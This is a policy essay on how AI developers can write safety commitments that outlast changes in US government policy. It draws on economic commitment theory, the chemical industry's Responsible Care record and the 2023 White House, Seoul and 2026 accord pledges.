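# How AI developers can write safety commitments that outlast changes in government policy

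## What AI developers have promised and how US policy has changed since 2023

AI developers, often called labs, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 these companies have made many promises about how they will handle the dangers of their products, such as testing a model for its usefulness to hackers or weapon makers before releasing it, and guarding the files that make up a model against theft. A safety commitment is a promise of this kind, a statement about future conduct that the developer invites other people to rely on.

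Most of these commitments are voluntary. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and found only a few jurisdictions starting to turn such practices into legal requirements. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI, from the oversight of sentencing software in US courts to the European Union's AI Act, and judged the labs' voluntary commitments to have the weakest institutional design of the six. Rost included them because they are "the actually operative governance mechanism for the most capable AI systems". The governance of these systems therefore depends heavily on whether the commitments last through changes in US government policy, which have been frequent and at times abrupt since 2023.

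### Three forms of commitment

A scaling policy is a developer's published set of rules linking what its models can do to the safeguards it will apply. Anthropic first issued its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. Under such a policy, if testing suggests that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the model needs stronger protections than its predecessors had. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that kind of help.

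A developer can also write a promise into a contract with a customer. Anthropic sold its model Claude to the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War). Anthropic has written that its contracts with the department never covered mass surveillance inside the United States or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

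Companies also make public pledges together, usually with a government as sponsor. In July 2023, OpenAI and other companies pledged at the White House to "red-team" their major new models, which means having people inside and outside the company attack a model to find its failures. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reprints the full list of pledges.

A change in government policy can affect these promises in different ways. The sponsor of a pledge can leave office, and the other party to a contract may be the government itself, as it was for Anthropic. A scaling policy has no sponsor or other party, so officials can't cancel it, but they can make it harder or easier for a developer to follow.

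### Timeline, July 2023 to December 2026

- July 21, 2023: President Joe Biden's White House announced voluntary commitments from seven US companies, as the Associated Press reported in *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree...* (2023). A second round followed in September, on much the same terms, with the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023).
- October 30, 2023: Biden signed executive order 14110, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its section 4.2 required developers to test models and report to the government, and the Mercatus Center notes that Biden drew the authority for this from the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law.
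- January 20, 2025: Donald Trump revoked order 14110 on the first day of his second term. In the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) it is the 59th of 78 entries, between an order on Covid vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank.
- May 2025: The Commerce Department announced that it would rescind Biden's "AI diffusion" rule, a set of export controls, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).
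- December 11, 2025: Trump signed an order against state AI laws, which the Federal Register (2025) carried a few days later. He told the Attorney General to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge such laws in court.
- February 27, 2026: Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk to national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Talks had failed over the two excluded uses, as Anthropic explained in *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026).
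- June 2, 2026: Trump signed executive order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He asked agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government their most cyber-capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.
- June 12, 2026: The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and the company switched both off for every customer, as it announced in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, according to a company notice that Willison (2026) reposted.
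- August 2026: Officials and leading AI companies settled the voluntary framework at a White House meeting, but the government kept the text private, as Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).
- September 29, 2026: Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.
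- Autumn 2026: Trump spoke on both sides of the guardrails question, sometimes on one day. At the signing he called the accord "morally binding" and likened it to a constitution, yet that same morning he had vowed not to "stifle" the technology, and he wanted the companies to police themselves, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.
- Early December 2026: The June framework and the September accord are both still voluntary, and Congress has passed no law requiring developers to test a model before release.

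People close to the September accord already interpret it differently. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it and told reporters it was only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks treated the matter as more or less settled, according to Basu. The signatories acknowledged in the text that it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law.

### Four kinds of policy shift

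Most of these events fall into four kinds, and a promise that holds up well under one kind may do badly under another.

In a relaxation, government withdraws a rule or the threat of one. A clear example is Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Federal officials could no longer use the order to demand any testing or reporting that section 4.2 had required of developers. A developer that continued this work was now paying for something its rivals could skip. The revocation did not cover the 2023 pledges, because the companies had made them and there was no government act to revoke, but the companies lost an outside reason to keep them.

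Policy can also tighten, when the government imposes new duties or restrictions. The Commerce Department did this on June 12, 2026 to Anthropic, which already had safeguards in place and had spent weeks testing them with American and British officials. Tightening can affect even a cautious developer that already does more than the law requires, because officials may ask for something other than what the developer promised. Anthropic had built its defenses on the assumption that some narrow ways around them would always exist. As far as Anthropic could tell, the government acted because it had learned of one.

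The February 2026 break between Anthropic and the Pentagon arose from a contrary demand, in which the government asks for something the developer has promised not to allow. ASIS International reports that Hegseth had issued a memorandum in January directing that all of the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, which Anthropic's existing terms did not. A developer facing such a demand has to give up the promise or accept the consequences of keeping it, because doing more won't satisfy the government.

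Two governments with authority over a developer can also require or favor incompatible conduct, which is a conflict of jurisdictions. The December 2025 order created one inside the United States. In it, Trump complained of a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to produce false results. Developers doing business in Colorado then faced a state law that the Justice Department opposed. Such a law stays in force until a court blocks it or Congress preempts it (displaces it with federal law). Foreign governments can put a developer in the same position.

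Some of these changes don't fit neatly into one of the four categories. The White House meant the December order to relax rules, but it created a conflict because the states had not agreed to relax anything. The June framework and the September accord don't fit any of the four well, because in both the government asked for new promises and left the old ones unchanged.

One president was responsible for all four kinds in under seventeen months, so planning for policy to change only at elections, every four years, would have been a mistake. In June 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* described the result as a "shadow AI policy", in which a hands-off administration shaped the industry through one-off interventions without clear rules.

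### Why executive action reverses faster than a statute

How quickly a policy can be reversed depends mostly on how many people have to agree to reverse it. That number varies widely across the four kinds of legal instrument used to make US policy on AI. The times below are rough, and all have exceptions.

| Instrument | Who can issue it | Who can revoke or suspend it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
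| Executive order | The President alone, using powers that the Constitution or an existing law provides | The same President or the next one; a court can block it; Congress can override it by law | Weeks or months to draft; one day to revoke |
| Agency rule | An agency with power from Congress, normally after publishing a draft and taking public comments | The agency, normally by the same steps; a court can suspend it or strike it down; Congress can overturn it | Often a year or more in each direction; much less for export controls |
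| Procurement policy | The head of a department, by memorandum, for what that department buys | The same official, a successor or the President; a court can block it | Days to issue; months to work through existing contracts |
| Statute | Both houses of Congress with the President's signature, or two-thirds of each house without it | Congress, by passing another statute; a court, if the law is unconstitutional | Months at best, usually years; most bills never pass |

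Executive Order 14110 lasted 448 days before President Trump revoked it with a single line. Bringing part of it back was nearly as easy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some tasks in the June 2026 order resemble tasks in the revoked one, though the emphasis moved from the safety of AI systems to protection against cyberattacks. The president also controlled the timing. According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, the White House had invited top AI executives to the signing of a nearly identical order in late May, then abruptly called it off. Trump signed the June order less than two weeks later.

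What a president can do quickly is also limited. Trump wanted state AI laws gone, but his December 2025 order could not repeal them. Instead, it gave the Attorney General 30 days to form the task force and the Commerce Department 90 days to list the most onerous state laws. It also told Commerce to withhold some broadband money from the states on that list, and asked two advisers to draft a bill for Congress. These measures depend on a judge, a state legislature or Congress to act, so a state statute that a developer had shaped its promises to fit was still in force after the order was signed.

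Agency rules are in between. To repeal an ordinary rule, an agency usually has to publish its plan, take comments and give reasons that will hold up in court, just as it did when it made the rule. It can get some of the effect sooner by announcing that it won't enforce the rule, as the Commerce Department did with the AI diffusion rule in May 2025.

Procurement policy can change faster because the government is acting as a customer. Hegseth did not need a vote or a comment period to change the terms on which the Pentagon buys AI. An ASIS International article notes that the department's own limits on autonomous weapons are just as easy to change. That is a reason for a supplier to want its own terms in the contract. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein, quoted in the same article, argued that Anthropic would likely have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had legislated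 on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

Some statutes give the executive powers it can use quickly, and those powers remain available for decades. An analysis of the June 2 order in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully create a licensing system for AI models without authority from an existing statute or a new one. Trump had disclaimed any such system in the order itself. Ten days after the order, a Commerce Department letter to Anthropic took two models off the market. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but the government did not publish it or name its legal basis. Just Security thought the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce privately inform a company that an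 activity now needs a license. The controls lasted 18 days. No agency could have proposed an ordinary rule, taken comments on it and repealed it in that time.

Trump's executive orders of January 2025, December 2025 and June 2026 all end with the same standard paragraph, under which they create no rights that anyone can enforce against the United States in court, even while the orders are in force. A company that had planned its releases around the June order's disclaimer of licensing could not have sued to enforce it ten days later.

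## What makes a promise credible and what makes it enforceable

The disclaimer in the June order turned out to be neither enforceable nor credible, though a promise can be one without the other. A promise is enforceable when an identified party can get a remedy for breach from a court or regulator. It is credible when other people have good reason to expect the promisor to keep it even after doing so becomes burdensome.

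*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), a founding work on how people bind themselves, gives two examples in which credibility and enforceability differ. In the first, a client has a valid contract claim against a contractor with no assets. The client can win in court but will collect nothing, so has little reason to count on the work. In the second, two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Neither plans to sue, and each is tempted to let the other pay first and then keep the money. Schelling makes the promise credible without a court by splitting the gifts into many small installments. Each donor can stop as soon as the other does, so neither risks more than one small payment, and both have good reason to continue.

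### Why a sincere promise can fail

A developer can make a promise sincerely and still have good reason to break it later. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan that is best when it is announced may no longer be best when it has to be carried out. The classic account is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977).

Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain and announces that it will never build dams there. If people believed this, they would build their houses elsewhere. But they can predict that once the houses are standing, the government will prefer to protect them. So they build on the flood plain, and the army engineers then build dams and levees. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that policy would have had less reason to do the work.

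The mathematics is short. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in two periods, x₁ and x₂ people's decisions in those periods, and S a measure of how well society does. When the second period arrives, x₁ has already happened, so the government picks the π₂ that satisfies

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

The best plan, seen from the start, satisfies a longer equation:

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂x₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁] = 0

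The added part measures how people's expectations about policy in period two change what they do in period one. On the flood plain, this is the effect of expected dams on the decision to build. By period two that effect is in the past, so a government choosing afresh has no reason to count it. Kydland and Prescott stressed that the government in their model considers the whole future at every step, so shortsightedness is not the cause.

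A safety promise can have the same structure. A developer that promises to hold back a dangerous model gains trust right away, while customers are deciding whether to buy and officials are deciding whether to regulate. By the time a model fails its tests, many of those decisions have been made, so holding it back costs the developer money and brings little in return. Outsiders can foresee this, so they may discount the promise from the start.

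### Ways to bind oneself

People can make a promise credible by visibly changing their own future incentives. Schelling imagined a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that the limit is $16,000. Stating that limit achieves little, because the seller knows that the buyer could pay more.

The buyer could make paying more impossible by sending an agent whose board has authorized at most $16,000 and can't meet again for months. Banks do something similar with time locks on their vaults. A developer might do it by never training a version of a model without safeguards, so that it has no such version to hand over quickly when an official asks for one.

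The buyer could also put up security by making an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied this idea to trade between companies and called the security a hostage. He noted that credible commitments appear mainly where companies have made specialized investments that they can't reverse. A hostage works only if its holder would keep it after a breach. Schelling pointed out that the seller can offer the third party a small sum to call off the bet. A developer that places money in escrow has the same problem if the holder is an agency that might later want the promise broken.

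Staking a reputation is the most widely available way to make a promise credible, and sometimes the only one. It requires publicity, because other people have to know what was promised and whether the promisor kept it. In Schelling's example of failure, the US agency running the Marshall Plan said in 1950 that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not settled how much each country would have received otherwise, so nobody could check whether it had rewarded or punished anyone. A developer's promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards has the same flaw. Schelling thought a bargain might have to be about something observable, even if that isn't quite what the parties care about.

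Finally, the promisor can give the decision to someone else. When a driver is settling a car accident out of court, the driver's insurance company can seem more likely to sue than the driver, because the company also has future accidents to consider. The promisor can also give the decision to a court. Schelling pointed out that a corporation's legal privileges include the "right" to be sued, which lets it borrow money and sign contracts. An AI developer may want its promises to be enforceable for a similar reason.

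All of these methods depend on who can release the promisor. The person who receives a promise can normally waive it. If a developer has made a promise only to the White House, a new president who doesn't want it can release the developer, and nobody else has standing to object.

### When a developer keeps a promise

A simple condition puts these pieces together. A developer that looks only at costs and benefits will keep a promise when

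C ≤ pL + R + H

Here C is the cost of keeping the promise. The legal term, pL, is the chance p that someone brings a case and wins, multiplied by the penalty L. R is the value of the reputation the developer would lose by breaking the promise, including future deals that depend on trust, and H is whatever the developer has posted as security. Enforceability affects only pL, while credibility depends on the whole inequality and on whether outsiders can see that it would hold across the costs the developer is likely to face.

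Suppose a developer has promised to delay a model for three months if tests show that it gives serious help to hackers, and the tests show that it does. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars. The initial legal penalty is a 20% chance of a $200 million federal fine, or an expected fine of $40 million.

| Situation (invented figures) | Cost of keeping (C) | Legal penalty (pL) | Reputation (R) | Security (H) | Total cost of breaking | Does the developer keep the promise? |
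|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shift | 100 | 40 | 50 | 20 | 110 | Yes |
| After a relaxation | 130 | 0 | 50 | 20 | 70 | No |
| After a contrary demand | 250 | 0 | 90 | 20 | 110 | No |

When the government relaxes its policy, it repeals the rule behind the fine, so the legal penalty drops to zero. That alone would make breaking the promise the less costly choice, because keeping it costs 100 and breaking it would cost only 70. The cost of keeping it also rises to 130, because rivals no longer have to wait and will take customers during the delay.

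In the contrary demand, a government department wants the model immediately and threatens to cancel $150 million of business. The largest change is in the cost of keeping the promise, which rises to 250. The federal fine disappears, since a government that is demanding the breach is unlikely to punish it. But the dispute is in the news, so more people would notice the developer giving in, and the reputational loss from doing so rises to 90. The total cost of breaking the promise is back at 110, where it began. The promise still fails because this is far less than the cost of keeping it.

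The source of the legal penalty matters a great deal. If the penalty came from a state law or a private contract, a federal relaxation would leave the 40 in place. Breaking the promise would then cost 110 and keeping it would cost 130, so another 20 of security would close the gap. Under the contrary demand, the gap would still be 100 even with this independent penalty, and few companies would post that much security. In this example, careful drafting can plausibly protect a promise from a relaxation, but it helps much less against a determined government customer.

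The condition doesn't cover a company that keeps a promise because its managers believe it is right. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 and lost its federal business. Outsiders can't easily tell whether its managers expected the gain in reputation to outweigh that loss or simply thought the two uses were wrong. A company may keep a promise at a loss, but others can't rely on this unless they know its managers well and expect them to stay.

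### What the theory of regulatory threat predicts

A relaxation of policy is also dangerous because it can weaken the threat of a law. Many economists think companies volunteer largely to forestall a law, and if so, the promise is valuable to them because of that threat.

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modeled a polluter and a regulator who can either strike a voluntary deal or wait to see whether the legislature acts. Suppose a law would cost the company $100 million and has a 60% chance of passing. The company should then be willing to spend up to $60 million on a voluntary deal that prevents it. If the chance falls to 10%, the company's limit is $10 million. The regulator will accept less than the law would require, because the law might not pass. Segerson and Miceli found that with one company there is always a deal that benefits both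 sides, but the amount of cleanup in it depends on how likely legislation is. A deal is harder to reach with several companies, because each can hope that the others will do enough to prevent the law.

There is some empirical evidence for this. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) used conservation group membership as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led firms to cut their toxic releases. In the paper's theory, organizing for a new law takes effort from voters, and companies cut pollution just enough that voters don't find that effort worthwhile.

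When the threat recedes, then, voluntary effort will probably shrink, though it may shrink slowly. A developer that has already hired testers and built secure data centers has spent much of the money and may as well keep using them. Safety promises for the next generation of models lack that protection because they are mostly about future spending.

A voluntary agreement may be a sign that the threat of government action is weak. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, studied programs that offer companies modest technical help and good publicity for reaching environmental goals. He showed that officials may fall back on these programs when political opposition has made a tax impossible, whereas earlier work had treated them as a low-cost substitute for clumsy regulation. Glachant, in *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, found that even unenforceable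 agreements can leave society better off than legislation when lobbyists have a strong hold on Congress, provided that neither the polluter nor the regulator heavily discounts the future.

### The chemical industry's experience

Researchers have studied how promises without penalties turned out in one voluntary program, Responsible Care. US chemical companies created it in October 1989, five years after an accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Every member of the main trade association had to sign up to ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies to reduce pollution but not by how much, and each company graded its own progress once a year. A member of the association's board described the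 approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

King and Lenox used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants that belonged to about 1,500 firms. Of those firms, 130 were in the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what its size and branch of the industry would predict, so that a company would not look dirty just because it was large or did a dirtier kind of work.

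Companies with higher emissions than predicted were more likely to be members. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where firms' yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. This small gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, but that is a weak test because it relies only on companies that joined or left partway through. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the program did harm, and more confident that it had not sped up its members' progress.

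The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but the change in pace after 1990 came mostly from companies outside the program. Non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2. One explanation King and Lenox offered is that outsiders turned their attention to non-members. Members may instead have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

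King and Lenox contrast this case with the nuclear power industry, which polices itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute twice gave the federal regulator its private assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suspected that this explained the difference between the two cases, and proposed that self-regulation may need penalties from outsiders who are well informed about each company.

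Later studies partly confirm their findings. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using statistical methods designed to correct for companies choosing whether to join. The study found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the program, a large effect when the average plant was cutting pollution by 4% a year.

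The same two economists found a quite different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. A different method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants. The difference between accidents and pollution makes sense if companies keep the promises that also serve their own interests. An explosion destroys the owner's plant and makes the news, while a steady release of chemicals mostly harms other people, who may never find out. If AI is similar, promises to protect a model's files from theft should hold up better than promises to limit harm to strangers.

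Outside inspection did not obviously help. From 2005, the program required every member to get certified by an independent third party. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents. An inspector makes a breach more likely to be discovered, but this changes little in the keep-or-break condition if the company faces only minor consequences afterwards.

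### The case against rigidity

*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business article on King's research, lists forums for negotiating and creating new rules among the features of more effective programs, along with outside pressure and impartial checks. This suggests that a developer should not make its promises as hard to change as possible.

A developer may abandon a promise entirely if the promise can't adjust to changed circumstances. In the invented example, once the rules are relaxed, keeping the three-month delay would cost the developer 130 and abandoning it would cost 70, so the public gets no delay. Suppose the promise had said from the start that if the federal rule disappeared, the delay would shrink to one month and the developer would publish its test results. If this cost 45, and breaking the promise still cost 70, the developer would keep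 it. The public would get a shorter delay than the original three months, but that is better than none. Anthropic's decision to drop the pause commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy gave a real example of this argument in AI.

Schelling warned that a concession may expose an earlier commitment as a fraud and make people doubt any new one. He noted that people who need to back down look for a way to reinterpret their original promise, ideally one that the other side finds persuasive. A developer that needs to back down from a policy with no written exceptions will be looking for that reinterpretation in public, under pressure and with money at stake.

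Schelling also makes the argument against flexibility. Any loophole visible to others weakens a commitment, and vague limits are the worst kind because everyone involved may prefer to decide that the limit hasn't been reached. A clause that lets a developer drop a safeguard "if circumstances change" commits the developer to very little.

However, a commitment can be flexible without giving the developer discretion. Kydland and Prescott's case for rules allows a rule to depend on events, as long as people can observe them. A term such as "three months, or one month if Congress or an agency repeals the rule" changes with events but leaves the developer nothing to decide. Such a term is riskier when the developer can influence the event or is the only one who judges whether it has happened.

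Schelling also recommended dividing a large commitment into small ones, as lenders do when they collect a loan in installments. A developer that has promised ten safeguards, each with its own deadline, can fail on one of them under pressure and still be bound by the other nine.

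## Joint pledges sponsored by a government

When one developer promises to hold back a risky model, a rival can release its own and take the customers. A joint pledge reduces that problem because a developer is less likely to lose customers by keeping a promise its competitors have also made. A government sponsor can bring the rivals together and draw attention to their pledge. But each company then depends on the sponsor staying interested and on the other signatories staying in the pledge.

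### The 2023 White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The White House text from September has eight commitments:

1. Have staff and outside experts attack major new models to find flaws and dangerous abilities.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and with governments.
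3. Protect unreleased model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and disloyal employees.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish a report on each major new model's abilities and limits.
7. Do research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

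Some of these commitments are fairly concrete. The third, for example, includes giving access to the model weights only to people whose jobs require it, which an inspector could check. It is much harder to say what would violate the seventh, in which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams".

Even the concrete promises apply only to certain models, and which models depends on when a company signed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the July version covered models more powerful than the industry frontier, then represented by models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September version covered models more powerful than the signing company's own "current most advanced model". If "current" means the day of signing, the pledge covers nearly every large model released since, but if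 it means the day of each release, a company could release a model slightly weaker than its best and the pledge would not apply to it.

### A promise that lasts until regulation arrives

The companies also "intend" the commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into ...". In 2023 it was sensible to plan for regulation to replace the commitments. The White House described them as a step toward a legal regime, and Biden signed Executive Order 14110 three months after the first round.

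Then Trump revoked the order and the handover stopped. Read literally, the pledges would now last longer, since the event that would end them was further away and might never happen. But a company that wanted to leave would have several arguments for doing so.

A company that wants to drop the 2023 White House commitments could most easily argue that "intend" describes what the companies had in mind at the time, so a company that later changes its mind has not clearly broken anything. It could also argue that regulation did arrive, because the testing and reporting duties in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 overlapped with the first commitment. If the order counted as regulation, that commitment may have ended while the order was in force, and the text has no term that revives it after a repeal.

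The text doesn't specify whose regulations count, either. A company could point to the European Union's AI Act, or to a law in one American state, and consider itself released from its commitments everywhere. It's also unclear whether a law on watermarks would end only the watermark commitment or all eight. Nobody is responsible for settling these questions, and a company that thinks a commitment has lapsed doesn't have to announce it.

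Better drafting could easily have fixed most of this. The companies could have named the jurisdiction, applied the end date to each commitment separately, and agreed that a commitment would resume if the law replacing it was no longer in force. Replacing "intend" with "will" would have been harder for them to accept, because a company that dropped a commitment would then have had to admit to breaking its word.

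### What the companies said when the sponsor changed

Between the November 2024 election and Trump's inauguration, a FedScoop reporter asked all 16 signatories whether they planned to stick to the pledges. *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports only three answers close to a yes. Inflection said its commitments remained, Scale AI said it intended to follow through, and Nvidia said its position had not changed.

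Four others replied without answering the question. OpenAI said that it was committed to working with the Trump administration, as it had been with Biden's, and pointed to two posts in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, congratulated Trump and stressed American leadership in AI. Amazon and Salesforce made general statements about responsible AI. IBM argued against burdensome rules such as mandatory third-party audits. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and FedScoop printed no answer from the remaining seven.

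No company said it was withdrawing, but this is only weak evidence that the pledge was durable, because a company can let a pledge like this one lapse without telling anyone. Companies also had reason to answer vaguely, since announcing a withdrawal would attract criticism and reaffirming a Biden-era pledge might have annoyed the incoming president.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, wrote to signatories in December 2024 to ask what progress they had made, but not whether they still stood by the pledges. Amazon (2025) replied on January 28, eight days after Trump revoked the order, that it continued to invest in safety "in line with those commitments". It described testing its Nova models for dangerous abilities and adding invisible watermarks to the images and videos they generate. On security, it discussed encrypting customer data but not how it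 guards its own model weights.

Google had replied on January 17 with an account of each of the eight commitments, including a magazine award for its work on climate change. Inflection gave the most candid answer, admitting that it had no formal watermarking system and was still exploring ways to bring in independent experts to evaluate its models.

These replies suggest that the work continued for at least the first days of the new administration, but they don't show that the pledge was the reason. Companies have their own business reasons for watermarking tools and security teams, and a company asked to report progress will naturally list whatever it has been doing.

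### Scoring the signatories

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to find out whether the companies kept their promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the pledge, and scored 16 companies on every indicator. They searched each company's blog posts, research papers, safety policies and other documents, and used an AI search tool to find more. A company got one point for an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise.

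The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024 and the evidence stopped at the end of that year. Companies that signed earlier tended to do better. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and each scored at least 60%. These are also among the largest and richest developers, so their scores can't show whether membership made a difference.

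Companies scored lowest by far on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, or about 8 of a possible 48 points. Eleven companies got zero, including Meta and Nvidia. The scores were low partly because the White House asked very different businesses to sign the same text. Wang and colleagues note that some signatories largely don't develop models, so a promise to guard weights meant little for them.

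A zero may also mean only that a company disclosed nothing. The signatories had agreed to publish proof only under the sixth commitment, and a company may have good security reasons not to describe its defenses. Inflection scored zero for protecting its weights, based on evidence up to December 31, 2024. On January 16, 2025, it told the Brennan Center by email that it encrypted its weights and allowed only staff who had passed extra background checks to handle them. Inflection may have been doing this all along, or it may have overstated its protections, since nobody outside the company had checked the email's claims.

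The study has two further limits as evidence of whether pledges outlast a change in policy. It does not estimate what the companies would have done without the pledge. Its evidence also ends three weeks before Trump took office, so the 53% measures performance while the sponsor was still in the White House. Repeating the study with evidence from 2025 and 2026 would be much more informative about durability.

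Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what evidence counts as completion, and that companies report on each promise, for instance six months after signing. Such reports would have helped in early 2025, because the public could have compared a dated report with the next one and easily noticed if one was missing.

### Seoul and the effect of a deadline

The next big joint pledge did include a deadline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before a summit in France in February 2025. Each framework was to set out the level of risk the company considered intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

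The deadline fell three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, so it was a small test of whether companies would keep a pledge with foreign sponsors. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in the final days, but several other signatories published nothing in time. xAI posted a draft and said it would finish a revised version within three months, but it missed that date as well and published a final policy only in August 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, several weeks before publishing a full safety report on it, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments.

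The deadline seems to have mattered, even though nobody was fined. Three large American companies finished a document on time when the US government had just stopped asking for such documents, and outsiders could tell exactly which companies were late.

### The 2026 White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, compared with 16 for the 2023 pledge. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. All but xAI had also signed the 2023 pledge. The other 11 signatories of that pledge, including Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign the accord.

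Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and audits". The first layer is internal controls on what models can do, including controls to stop them from hacking into other systems. In the second, an internal team checks that those controls work. In the third, an outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. In the fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

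The 2023 signatories promised outside testing of their models. The accord's auditor instead examines the company's controls, which is potentially a much deeper inspection. But the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so a developer with modest controls that work could pass. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) similarly objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

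The four layers omit several subjects from 2023, including watermarks, the protection of model weights and research on discrimination. They also omit public reporting, since the auditor's findings go to the board. The signatories committed to little that was new. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies already followed several of the practices.

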